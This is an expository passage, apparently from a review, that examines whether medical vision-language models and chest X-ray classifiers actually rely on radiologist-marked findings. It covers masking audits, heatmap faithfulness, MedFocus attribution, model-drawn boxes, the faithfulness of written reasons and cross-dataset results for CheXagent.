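RAD-DINO's result is more surprising. It changed only 27 of 430 answers when the marked region was hidden, even though it was the most accurate system in the audit and followed the label best when the researchers swapped radiographs. On the 290 cases that all four image-using systems answered correctly, RAD-DINO's CGR was only 2.4%, while those of the three multimodal systems ranged from 15.5% (Qwen3-VL-32B) to 28.6% (MedGemma-1.5-4B). The difference between the systems therefore does not come from each being correct on different cases.

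The exact rates change by several points with the prompt and the image resolution. Telling Qwen3-VL-32B in the prompt that it was a radiologist raised its CGR from 17.5% to 22.4%. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated 100 cases with sharper images of 512 by 512 pixels, the CGR of MedGemma-1.5-4B fell from 37.3% to 30.6%. The three multimodal image-using systems ranked in the same order each time.

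### The rates differ most between findings

The next table gives the CGR for each finding. The last column shows how many of 15 sampled boxes each of two radiologists judged to cover the finding's main location.

| Finding | Boxes tested | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-VL-32B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | RAD-DINO | Accurate boxes, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100 | 48.0 | 3.0 | 35.1 | 1.0 | 15 and 15 |
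| Pneumonia | 97 | 46.2 | 34.5 | 53.1 | 17.4 | 9 and 6 |
| Consolidation | 76 | 9.2 | 32.7 | 37.7 | 1.4 | 4 and 4 |
| Edema | 43 | 50.0 | 29.6 | 69.7 | 4.9 | 1 and 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 37 | too few | too few | 45.5 | 25.0 | 13 and 7 |
| Atelectasis | 35 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6 and 8 |
| Pleural effusion | 34 | 5.9 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 7 and 6 |
| Lung opacity | 30 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 and 1 |

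Hiding a lung opacity (any abnormally white area in the lung) changed only one of 113 answers across the four systems. Hiding an enlarged heart changed almost half of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers but only 3% of Qwen3-VL-32B's, even though both models saw the same films with the same masks. Inaccurate boxes can't explain this difference, since both radiologists accepted every heart box they rated.

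Qwen3-VL-32B may have answered Yes to the heart question almost automatically, or it may have relied on signs that often accompany an enlarged heart, such as congested lungs. The black mask may also have revealed the heart's size, because a box drawn tightly around the heart is as wide as the heart.

The pneumothorax row has gaps because the models almost always missed the finding. Gemma-4-26B was correct on two of the 37 cases and Qwen3-VL-32B on one, which left almost no correct answers to test.

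Edema has some of the highest rates in the table, even though the radiologists accepted almost none of its boxes. The rates are high partly because the edema answers are fragile. Blacking out the far corner as a control changed between 12% and 27% of the correct edema answers from the multimodal image-using systems, more than for any other finding with at least ten correct answers. A high CGR for one finding can therefore mislead unless one subtracts the control rate.

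### Why a low rate need not mean a shortcut

If a model's answer stays the same after masking, the model may not be using the finding, or it may be using evidence elsewhere in the film. The simplest example is a second box for the same finding. Each mask covers only one box, and in 176 of the 452 cases the radiologist had drawn two, so the other stayed visible. On the 276 cases with a single box, the CGR was higher for Gemma-4-26B (37.6% instead of 29.8%) and slightly higher for MedGemma-1.5-4B and RAD-DINO, but lower for Qwen3-VL-32B (13.3% instead of 17.5%). Second boxes therefore explain some of the unchanged answers, but probably not most.

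Evidence can also lie outside every box. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that subtle or diffuse findings may have no precise location. Edema usually affects both lungs, so a box over part of one lung leaves much of the edema visible. An effusion may extend past its box or leave a visible trace along the side of the chest.

The swap results help to tell these explanations apart. On consolidation, hiding the box changed 1.4% of RAD-DINO's correct answers and 9.2% of Gemma-4-26B's. Swapping in an image from a patient with the opposite label changed at least 66.7% of correct answers for both systems. The comparison is rough because the swaps also cover correct No answers and questions from MIMIC-CXR. Both systems evidently respond to something in the image that goes with consolidation and lies mostly outside the box. It could be more consolidation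 or a tube.

For atelectasis, however, three of the four systems rarely changed an answer even in the opposite-label swap. That swap also replaces the evidence outside the box, so a default answer of Yes is the more likely explanation.

All four image-using systems also had a higher CGR on back-to-front films than on front-to-back ones, but the gap was statistically significant only for Gemma-4-26B, which had by far the largest (72.1% against 21.0%). Patients on front-to-back films tend to be sicker and may have more signs of illness outside the box, which could explain the difference. But enlarged hearts make up 30% of the back-to-front cases and only 20% of the others, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not adjust for this.

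### Radiologists looking at the same masks

To measure how often human readers change their answers when the marked region is hidden, Lotfinia and colleagues showed masked films to two board-certified radiologists. Reader A had eight years of experience and Reader B had ten. Both read 200 cases covering the eight MS-CXR findings, 100 with the finding present and 100 with it absent.

Reader A was correct on 86.0% of the original films and Reader B on 82.0%. Among the eight systems, RAD-DINO scored highest at 73.0%, followed by MedGemma-1.5-4B at 71.5%. The text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, had the lowest score, 50.0%. The readers had the advantage of seeing the films at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224.

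The image-using systems did worse than the radiologists mainly because of false alarms. They answered Yes to 40 to 49% of the questions about absent findings, compared with 14% for Reader A and 26% for Reader B. When the finding was present, RAD-DINO was correct in 95% of cases, more often than either radiologist.

The readers then saw the 100 finding-present films with a black rectangle over either the marked region or the far corner. Different versions of a film appeared in separate sessions. If the rectangle covered the region they needed, they were to give their best judgment from the rest of the image.

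With the marked region hidden, Reader A changed 38.4% of 86 correct answers and Reader B changed 13.3% of 90. The rates for the three multimodal image-using systems fell between these, at 20.5 to 27.7%. With the corner hidden instead, Reader A changed 4.7% of the correct answers and Reader B changed none. The readers' premiums, meaning the differences between the two rates, are therefore 33.7 and 13.3 points.

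Reader B is the best evidence that a low rate of changed answers does not prove a shortcut. This radiologist was right in 82% of all cases and could still answer most of the questions with the marked region hidden. RAD-DINO changed even fewer answers, but the 6.9-point gap on the 87 films that both had answered correctly was not statistically significant.

RAD-DINO may still rely on different evidence than Reader B does. A radiologist can infer an effusion from what remains visible around the rectangle, while a classifier may rely on a drain or on the general appearance of a very sick patient. The CGR would be low in either case. The readers' own rates also have a weakness, because the researchers masked only films with the finding present, and a reader who noticed this could have kept answering Yes. Reader B also readily answered Yes even when the finding was absent, which may have had a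 similar effect.

All three radiologists read another 80 cases, which the researchers had chosen by how many of four multimodal systems answered them correctly. The finding was present in every case, so LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers Yes, scored 100%. Reader A scored 73.8%, Reader B 58.8% and Reader C, who had six years of experience, 81.3%. Hiding the marked region changed 33.9% of Reader A's correct answers, 23.1% of Reader C's and none of Reader B's 47.

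### How good a reference are the boxes?

Two radiologists, Reader A and Reader C, rated each of the 120 sampled boxes as accurate, partial, inaccurate or impossible to tell. Reader A rated 47 boxes as accurate and Reader C rated 58, but only 40 were rated accurate by both.

Masking changed the radiologists' answers far more often when the box was accurate. Reader A rated 50 of the 100 boxes used in the reading test as accurate. When the mask covered one of these, Reader A changed 62.2% of the correct answers and Reader B changed 24.4%. The published rates imply that for the other boxes, which missed part of the finding or covered the wrong place, Reader A changed 5 of 41 correct answers and Reader B changed 1 of 45.

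Reader A's result is somewhat circular, because the same person decided where the finding was and which boxes covered it. Reader B, who did not rate any boxes, shows the same pattern. Enlarged hearts may also contribute, since they account for 12 of the 50 accurate boxes.

The multimodal image-using systems did not consistently change more of their correct answers when the box was accurate. The range was 18.9 to 35.9% for accurate boxes, compared with 20.5 to 27.7% for all boxes. Their answers may depend less than the radiologists' on the places where Reader A located the finding. With so few cases per system, though, the mix of findings could explain much of this result. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B rarely changed an answer about the heart, and all the heart boxes were accurate.

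These ratings limit what the boxes can be used for. It is reasonable to compare systems on the same boxes, because every system faces the same flaws. It is not reasonable to treat the CGR as the share of answers that rest on the disease, or to expect a good model to reach 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own audit and classified the systems by the swaps alone. They suggest masking all of a finding's boxes together and having several radiologists mark the reference region. It would also help to report results separately for boxes that independent radiologists accept, because the human rates changed most on those boxes.

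### Confidence is no guide

It would be convenient if a model were more confident when its answer depended on the marked region, because a doctor could then check the confidence instead of running the test. Lotfinia and colleagues took the probability that each system gave to its answer on the original film and compared the correct answers that later changed under the mask with those that did not. The average confidence was lower for the answers that changed:

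| System | Confidence, answers that changed | Confidence, answers that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RAD-DINO with classifiers | 68.7% | 91.2% |

The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. Some difference in this direction is almost inevitable, because a narrow lead is easier to overturn. If the margin m is the difference between the raw scores (logits) of a single Yes token and a single No token, the probability of Yes relative to No is

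P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A 95% probability corresponds to a margin of 2.9, and 99.7% to 5.8. If hiding the finding lowers both margins by 4, the 95% answer changes to No and the 99.7% answer remains Yes, although both depended equally on the marked region. A confident answer may therefore depend on the finding even if hiding it doesn't change the answer, but the table does show that high confidence doesn't guarantee that it does. LLaVA-Med-7B was on average 99.0% confident in its correct answers to these questions, and none of them changed under the mask.

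Another way to measure a model's conviction is to challenge its answers and see whether they change. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested a leading vision-language model on 60 image questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, showing it either the real image or a blank white one. When they asked once whether it was sure, the model changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. When they instead claimed that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4% with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one.

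Felizzi and colleagues found no sign that the model defends an answer more firmly when it has the image. The study is small, and it removed the whole image instead of a marked region. For 38 of the 60 questions, the model had given the same correct answer with and without the image in earlier runs, so the image may have added little support for those answers. Before any challenge, the model remarked on the blank image in 35 of the 60 questions, but it still answered confidently in 29 of those.

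## Do heatmaps, boxes and written reasons show what the model used?

A doctor can't easily run the masking test on a model's answer, because the test needs a radiologist's box around the finding. Developers often provide an explanation instead, such as a colored overlay on the radiograph, a box around the supposed evidence, or a few sentences of reasoning. Any of these can look convincing without matching what produced the answer. Researchers check them by changing part of the input and comparing the effect on the answer with the explanation.

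### What a heatmap measures

A heatmap gives each part of the image a number and colors the high numbers brightly. In an attention heatmap, the numbers come from the language model's attention weights. At each layer, the model updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. Sadanandan and Behzadan took the weights that the last text token gives to MedGemma-4B's 256 image tokens, averaged them over layers 10 to 20, and laid them out on the 16-by-16 image grid. Attention heatmaps are one kind of saliency map. Many others use gradients, which estimate how much the answer's score would change if part of the input changed slightly.

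Suppose a model says that the heart is enlarged, and the heatmap is brightest over the heart. The bright area means that the model drew information from the image tokens there, but it doesn't show what that information was or whether the answer depended on it, since later layers may not have used it. A token over the heart can also carry information about the lungs, because the image encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture. And the heart is near the middle of every chest film, so a map that is always brightest in the middle would look right for every question about the heart.

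### Hiding one patch at a time

To find out which parts of the image matter, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered one of the 256 patches with gray, ran the model again, and recorded how far the answer margin fell:

δ = m_original − m_occluded

They then restored the patch and moved on to the next. The 256 values form a causal map. A positive value means the patch supported the answer, and a negative value means hiding the patch made the model favor its answer more.

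They compared this map with the attention heatmap using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It ranks the patches once by attention and once by δ, and compares the two orders. With n patches, no ties, and d the difference between a patch's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ is +1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If four patches rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by attention and 2, 1, 4, 3 by effect, each rank difference d is 1 or −1, so ρ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

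The table gives the results on PadChest. The fine-tuned version of MedGemma had extra training that made its answers more consistent when the question was reworded. LLaVA-RAD is a model for chest radiographs.

| Model | Images | ρ (95% confidence interval) | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Causal map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 474 | −0.098 (−0.121 to −0.075) | 8.7% | 14.8% |
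| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in all layers | 474 | −0.168 (−0.190 to −0.146) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 637 | −0.117 (−0.130 to −0.104) | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD-7B | 637 | +0.137 (+0.117 to +0.156) | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The correlations are tiny, and their intervals exclude zero mostly because there were hundreds of images. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 1% for the original MedGemma-4B and under 3% for every model in the table. The minus signs don't show that these models systematically attend to the wrong places, especially since MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive on VinDr-CXR. In practice, the heatmap is almost useless for identifying which patches affect the answer.

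The last two columns suggest that a heatmap can mislead in either direction. MedGemma-4B depended on the marked region more than its attention indicated, and Qwen3-VL-8B depended on it less. But Qwen3-VL-8B's attention was nearly uniform in the examples Sadanandan and Behzadan show, so its 19.8% may largely reflect the size of the boxes.

### Why LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not grounding

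In related work by the same researchers, LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding a single patch can have little effect on it. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the effects, so patches that lower the margin by 0.001 and 0.002 get the same ranks as patches that lower it by 1 and 2. LLaVA-RAD's attention agrees slightly with the order of effects that are too small to change its answers.

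Sadanandan and Behzadan also note that 0.5% of LLaVA-RAD's causal map falls inside the box, which they take as a sign that the model barely uses the image. This is weaker evidence, because the share measures where the effects are, not how large they are. They count Qwen3-VL-8B as a model that does use the image, even though its share is only 3.1%.

### How far to trust the causal map

Each patch covers only 0.4% of the image. If an effusion extends over ten patches, hiding one leaves nine visible, and the margin may barely change whichever patch is hidden. The order of the patches would then be partly noise, which pulls the correlation toward zero even if the heatmap is good. For a very small abnormality, a patch may be too large and include normal tissue as well. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested Qwen3-VL-8B on an 8-by-8 grid to save memory, which made its patches four times as large, so its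 correlation isn't strictly comparable with the others.

They repeated the comparison with five other heatmap methods, this time ranking patches by the absolute value of δ. Attention and three of the other methods had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 for all three versions of MedGemma, and a fourth had a correlation close to zero.

The fifth, RISE, had a correlation of about 0.01 with the causal map. RISE hides many random combinations of patches and estimates each patch's importance only from changes in the output, so one would expect it to agree at least somewhat with a map made by hiding patches one at a time. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the result to the models barely responding to random masking. Hiding many patches at once is a different intervention, but the lack of agreement is still a reason not to treat the single-patch map as a complete account of what the model used.

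### Overlap with the radiologists' marks

Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked whether the heatmaps fall on the findings. This is separate from whether the heatmaps are faithful, because a faithful heatmap should miss the effusion if the model relies on a catheter.

One test on 637 PadChest images measured how much of the radiologist's box was covered by the hottest tenth of MedGemma-4B's attention map. Coverage was 3.7%, compared with 4.2% for a shifted box, 5.2% for a random box far away, and 4.8% for a box of random size. The radiologist's box therefore had the lowest coverage of the four. Without the other three boxes as controls, any overlap might look like evidence of grounding.

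On 643 CheXlocalize cases, no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total value inside the radiologist's outline. Some heatmaps did better when judged by their hottest point, which for the best one fell inside the outline in about half of the cases.

Two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest radiographs, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as positive controls. If their heatmaps had also failed, the test itself might have been at fault. Both classifiers' heatmaps fitted the true outlines significantly better than shuffled ones, so Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the problem lies in the vision-language models' heatmaps rather than in the test.

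The contrast in their results is smaller than this suggests. On CheXlocalize, the better MedGemma maps located findings about as well as DenseNet121, a classifier that is supposed to pass. DenseNet121 placed only 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outline, compared with 21.4% for the best MedGemma map. DenseNet121's hottest point was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more than with shuffled outlines. One MedGemma version, with a map that combines attention and gradients, reached 39.7%, which was 17.1 points more than with shuffled outlines.

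The case against the heatmaps therefore rests mainly on PadChest and the patch-occlusion test. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report a patch-occlusion correlation for either classifier, so we don't know what score a good heatmap would get on that test.

### Measuring the effect of whole anatomical regions

A more direct approach is to hide a meaningful part of the chest and report the measured effect as the explanation. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedFocus, a method that does this with 11 named regions, including each lung, the heart, and the angles where an effusion collects.

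MedFocus first finds these regions in the patient's film by matching it to a normal radiograph whose regions are known. To do this, it calculates how to rearrange the brightness of one picture into the shape of the other with the least movement. The calculation lets some brightness appear or disappear, because disease changes how much white the film contains. A medical segmentation model then refines the regions' borders.

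Next, MedFocus blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four left-right pairs such as both lungs. For each one, it adds up the falls in the log-probability of the words in the original answer:

Δ = Σ_t max(0, log p_original(y_t) − log p_masked(y_t)),

where y_t is the answer's t-th token and each probability takes the preceding tokens as given. If hiding the heart lowers the probability of a one-word "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.30, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. The region or pair with the largest Δ becomes the explanation. If none of them lowers the probability to less than 75% of its original value, MedFocus returns the whole image.

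To test MedFocus against 11 other methods, Xiong and colleagues needed cases where the marked region was known to affect the model's answer. They started with 6,170 questions about findings that radiologists had marked, from VinDr-CXR, PadChest-GR and ImaGenome (region annotations for MIMIC-CXR images). For each of six models, they kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region, and did not change its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image instead.

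Only about 5% of the combinations of model and question passed (1,880 of roughly 37,000). On ImaGenome, about 34% of MedGemma-4B's correct answers passed the image-editing checks, compared with under 4% for the general-purpose Gemma3-4B. Gemma3-4B got 85% of these questions right, but the finding was always present, so it may answer Yes very often. Xiong and colleagues call the correct answers that failed "ungrounded", which is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the filter can also exclude answers based on evidence that the box doesn't capture, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

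The next table shows how well some of the methods recovered the marked region in the 1,880 cases. The score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and marked regions divided by the total area they cover.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best single head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
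| Grad-CAM (gradient heatmap) | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Sliding a small black patch | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Box drawn by the model | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Attention weighted by gradients highlighted nearly everything, so it covered practically 100% of the marked area in all three datasets. It appears to be the best of the older methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but its scores are roughly what one would get by outlining the entire film, which averages about 26% over all the cases. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the brightness cutoff for three other methods, their averages rose to between 25 and 26%, no better than outlining the entire film. MedFocus averaged 38%.

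MedFocus has an advantage on ImaGenome because the annotations refer to the same anatomical regions it chooses from. On VinDr-CXR, where radiologists drew boxes around the findings themselves, it barely beat the sliding patch. Its regions are too coarse for a small nodule. On ImaGenome, its explanations included the left lung in 75% of cases and the heart in only 3%. "Left lung" may correctly locate the evidence, but it doesn't show whether that evidence is fluid or a drain in the same lung.

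As a control, Xiong and colleagues also hid a box of the same size elsewhere. On part of the benchmark, the average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region hidden and 0.57 with the control box hidden. The comparison favors MedFocus somewhat, because it picks whichever region has the largest effect, while the control is a single fixed position. Still, the gap is large, and unlike an attention map, the explanation is based on a measured change in the model's output.

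### Boxes that the model draws

The model-drawn boxes in the table, which scored low, use the coordinates each model gave when asked for the evidence behind its answer. In all these cases, editing the marked region had changed the answer, so the models depended on a region that they then failed to box. They may have no reliable access to what drove their answers, or they may be bad at writing coordinates.

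Vision-language models do have trouble giving coordinates. *Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" on images from SLAKE, a radiology dataset with marked organs and abnormalities. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 had an average intersection over union of 16%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 9%. In a later version with newer models, GPT-5.5 did best with 24%. For comparison, a box that is always in the center of the image gets 10%.

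Small targets were much harder. GPT-5.5 averaged 44% on the largest quarter of the targets and 6% on the smallest. When the request named a side, such as the left kidney, GPT-5.1 put its box on the wrong half of the image in 42 of 56 cases, while GPT-5.5 never did. These requests test whether a model can find a named target, not whether a box explains an answer, and a model may well use a region whose coordinates it can't give.

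A fine-tuning experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a model can draw useless boxes and still answer as accurately as one that draws much better boxes. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions and answers. They also trained one copy on correct boxes and another on boxes shuffled between examples. The copy trained on correct boxes reached an average intersection over union of 39% and answered 78.4% of the short-answer questions correctly, compared with 2% and 79.7% for the copy trained on shuffled boxes.

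One could instead crop the image to the box before the model answers, so that the answer has to depend on what is inside it. The two versions of the paper report opposite effects on accuracy. In the original, cropping to the correct box raised accuracy for every model, with GPT-5 going from 64.1% to 68.7% on short-answer questions. In the later version, cropping lowered every tested model's accuracy on the questions where it applied, and GPT-5.5's overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 68.6%. Chen and colleagues now think the crop removes context the models need, although they haven't ruled out that the models do worse because cropped images are unfamiliar. Cropping changes what the model receives, so it can't show what the model used when it had the full film.

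### Written reasons

Xiong and colleagues give an example of a correct answer with a wrong reason. Gemma3-4B was asked whether a film showed surgical hardware in the bones. It said yes and described a metal plate running from the breastbone toward the ribs, but the hardware was in the left shoulder. Someone who read only the text would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, measures a related failure, in which a model describes visual evidence for an answer that stays the same whatever image it is shown.

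*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests written reasons by making controlled changes to the text and images of chest X-ray questions, including added cues. For example, one could add a remark that a colleague suspects an effusion. If the remark changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it and not just describe fluid in the chest.

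The six models' explanations mostly failed to identify what influenced their answers. On attribution, which measures this, proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, even though some of the open-source models were as accurate. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. Even when an explanation acknowledged an added cue, it was not necessarily grounded in the image.

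These scores depend on an evaluator's judgments of the explanations. Moll and colleagues compared its judgments with those of four radiologists using Kendall's tau-b, another rank correlation with a maximum of 1. Agreement was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for clinical fidelity and only 0.091 for whether the tone was suitably confident, so the attribution result is the most trustworthy of the three.

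Xiong and colleagues suggest that asking a model to reason before it answers might make it rely more on the image, because MedFocus much more often found a region that mattered when the models wrote out their reasoning. Longer answers can also produce this result, because Δ adds up the falls in log-probability over every token and ignores any rises. If hiding a region lowers the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by only 0.003, the total is 0.3, enough to pass the 75% threshold. A one-word answer would need the whole fall in a single token. The image-editing filter doesn't have this problem, and the number of cases that passed it rose only from 1,880 to 2,060 with reasoning.

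It is also unclear whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tests this in LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B by changing one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning (for example, "left" might become "right") and checking whether the answer follows. As a control, it also rewords the reasoning without changing any clinical fact. Whether the answer followed depended mainly on how and where the altered reasoning was inserted. A model that follows the altered text may therefore be responding to where that text appears in the prompt, so following it is poor evidence that the original reasoning led to the original answer.

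## Does dependence on the marked region hold on a second dataset?

The masking rates from Lotfinia and colleagues all come from one dataset, MS-CXR. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a masking test on two datasets with CheXagent-2-3b, a chest X-ray model with about 3 billion parameters, and got very different results. On VinDr-CXR, graying out the region a radiologist had boxed lowered the answer margin by 0.568 more than graying out a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.038, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.100.

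If the margin is a difference between raw scores (logits), the VinDr-CXR effect of 0.568 divides the odds of the model's answer by about 1.8. If an answer has a probability of 70% when the random region is hidden, its probability would fall to 57% when the finding is hidden. With an effect of 0.038, it would fall to 69%. The model would still print the same answer in both cases.

The PadChest result is an average, so findings where hiding the box raises the margin could cancel out a clear dependence on the marked region for other findings. But the interval is narrow and excludes average effects above 0.1, which is less than a fifth of the effect on VinDr-CXR.

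Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that CheXagent is grounded "on the annotation style it matches". The two averages are consistent with two readings of this conclusion. CheXagent may use the same evidence on both sets of films, with only the VinDr-CXR boxes covering it well. The problem would then lie in the test, and the model would be no less reliable for a Spanish patient than for a Vietnamese one. Alternatively, CheXagent may use the finding itself on films like those in VinDr-CXR and something else on PadChest films, which would be a problem with the model.

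### What CheXagent trained on

CheXagent's training data included images from both VinDr-CXR and PadChest, so the difference in results can't be explained by the model having trained only on VinDr-CXR images. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the 32 public datasets used to build CheXagent. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe VinDr-CXR as in-distribution, meaning similar to the training data, but by that standard PadChest is too. The full PadChest collection also has about nine times as many images as VinDr-CXR.

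CheXagent's training tasks include detecting and locating abnormalities, which require examples with marked regions. Chen and colleagues chose datasets with suitable annotations for each task, and VinDr-CXR consists largely of radiologists' boxes, so CheXagent was very probably trained on those boxes. PadChest's boxes come from PadChest-GR, which is not on the list of training datasets. CheXagent therefore probably learned where the Vietnamese radiologists draw boxes but had no chance to learn where the Spanish ones do.

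Training on boxes could plausibly change how a model answers yes-or-no questions. To output the coordinates of an effusion, the network has to extract information from where the fluid is, and it may then use the same information to answer whether there is an effusion. But this doesn't explain why the skill would fail to carry over to films from Alicante, where fluid looks much the same. For that to happen, CheXagent would also need to have learned something specific to the VinDr-CXR images or their boxes.

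CheXagent's localization score doesn't show whether dependence on the marked region holds on a second dataset, because the score comes from MS-CXR, one of the model's 32 training sources. On 149 MS-CXR phrases, its boxes had an average intersection over union of 62.7% with the radiologists' boxes. Chen and colleagues tested only accuracy on OpenI, the one chest X-ray collection they describe as wholly held out for testing disease identification. CheXagent picked the right finding from four options in 71.0% of the OpenI cases, compared with 56.9% on MIMIC-CXR and 68.6% on CheXpert. They take this as evidence that the model generalizes to an unfamiliar labelling scheme. They may well be right, but a model can keep its accuracy on a new dataset while relying on different parts of the image.

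### Different findings, different boxes

The two datasets also cover different findings, which alone can change the average. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, hiding the box changed 48.0% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers about enlarged hearts but only 5.9% of those about effusions. Suppose the model correctly answers 80 heart questions and 20 effusion questions in one dataset, and 20 heart questions and 80 effusion questions in another. The average would be 39.6% on the first dataset and 14.3% on the second, even though the rate for each finding is the same in both.

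PadChest-GR and VinDr-CXR do differ in their mix of findings. *Knowledge to Sight* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,285 pairs of an image and an abnormality from PadChest-GR to test models that draw boxes. In 644 of these pairs, the type of abnormality does not occur in VinDr-CXR. Reporting CheXagent's effect separately for each shared finding would show how much of the gap between the datasets comes from the mix.

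Radiologists drew the boxes differently in the two datasets. For VinDr-CXR, they marked what they could see, without clinical information. For PadChest-GR, they marked findings already mentioned in a report, whose writer may have known the patient's history. Some PadChest-GR findings may therefore be barely visible, and masking those removes little evidence. VinDr-CXR training images also have up to three radiologists' boxes around the same finding, which Li and colleagues merge into one. Masking a single radiologist's box hides a different area from masking the merged box.

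Box size affects the control as well as the test. If a box covers a quarter of the film, a random region of the same size will often cover part of the same finding, so both edits remove evidence and the difference between them shrinks. The control's position also matters. In their stricter control, Lotfinia and colleagues usually placed the black rectangle at the mirror image of the box, in the other half of the chest, and the three multimodal image-using systems kept 81.1 to 88.8% of their correct answers. When the rectangle was on the same side as the box, the systems kept 94.5 to 97.2%. For 11 boxes too large for either position, the rectangle went into the corner and overlapped the box, and the systems kept only 70.0 to 72.7%.

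These groups contain different cases, so they differ in more than position. But the choice of control also mattered on the same 452 cases, where MedGemma-1.5-4B's premium was 27.9 points with the rectangle in the far corner and 18.2 with the stricter control. If PadChest's boxes are larger than VinDr-CXR's, or its findings more often affect both lungs, a random control region would hide more of the evidence on PadChest.

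### How much could wording and label errors explain?

The wording of the question can't create an effect by itself, because it is the same whether the researcher hides the box or the random region, but it can change the size of the effect. If PadChest's name for a finding was rare in CheXagent's training data, the model may give a default answer and depend less on any part of the film. Researchers could easily check this by asking about the findings both datasets share in identical words.

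Label errors are easier to limit with arithmetic. If the finding is absent or the box is in the wrong place, hiding the box should on average do no more than hiding any other region. Suppose that CheXagent depends on correctly marked findings equally in both datasets, and that a share e of the PadChest boxes is wrong. The expected effect on PadChest is then

effect = (1 − e) × 0.568.

Box errors could reduce the effect to 0.038 only if 93% of the PadChest boxes were wrong. Reducing it to 0.100, the upper end of the confidence interval, would still require 82%. PadChest-GR surely has some errors, but radiologists drew its boxes and nothing suggests an error rate nearly that high. If CheXagent ignored the box on half of the PadChest questions because the findings were unfamiliar, the average effect would still be 0.284.

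Three modest differences between the datasets could still produce the whole gap together, without any change in how CheXagent processes a given finding. If half of the questions concern findings for which the box doesn't matter, the boxes for the rest remove only half of the effective evidence, and overlap with the control region halves the remaining effect, then the expected effect is 0.568 / 8 = 0.071, which lies inside the PadChest interval.

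I think exposure to the images is not the explanation, and label errors and wording probably play a small part. Training on VinDr-CXR's boxes, the mix of findings, and the size and placement of the boxes all remain possible explanations. The gray fill may also contribute, because CheXagent was tested on VinDr-CXR with only one way of hiding the finding.

### Models that draw the boxes

If a model learns one dataset's marking conventions, this should be easiest to see when the model draws boxes itself. Li and colleagues compared four box-drawing models on VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. MAIRA-2 writes radiology reports and marks the findings in them, and RadVLM is a conversational model for chest radiographs. Li and colleagues built the other two, K2Sight-Light and K2Sight-Base, which are small models trained on VinDr-CXR with short descriptions of what each abnormality looks like.

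The table gives mAP50 and RoDeO scores, both as percentages. mAP50 counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the radiologist's box is at least 50%, and is higher for models that find more of the marked abnormalities with fewer false boxes. RoDeO combines how well the model identifies the finding with how closely its box matches the radiologist's in position and shape. An asterisk marks a zero-shot test, meaning the model was not trained on that dataset.

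| Model | VinDr-CXR, mAP50 | PadChest-GR, mAP50 | VinDr-CXR, RoDeO | PadChest-GR, RoDeO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 4.9* | 19.2 | 26.9* | 25.5 |
| RadVLM | 21.9 | 10.6 | 52.2 | 39.7 |
| K2Sight-Light | 23.8 | 11.7* | 58.6 | 40.3* |
| K2Sight-Base | 24.2 | 13.1* | 55.4 | 41.7* |

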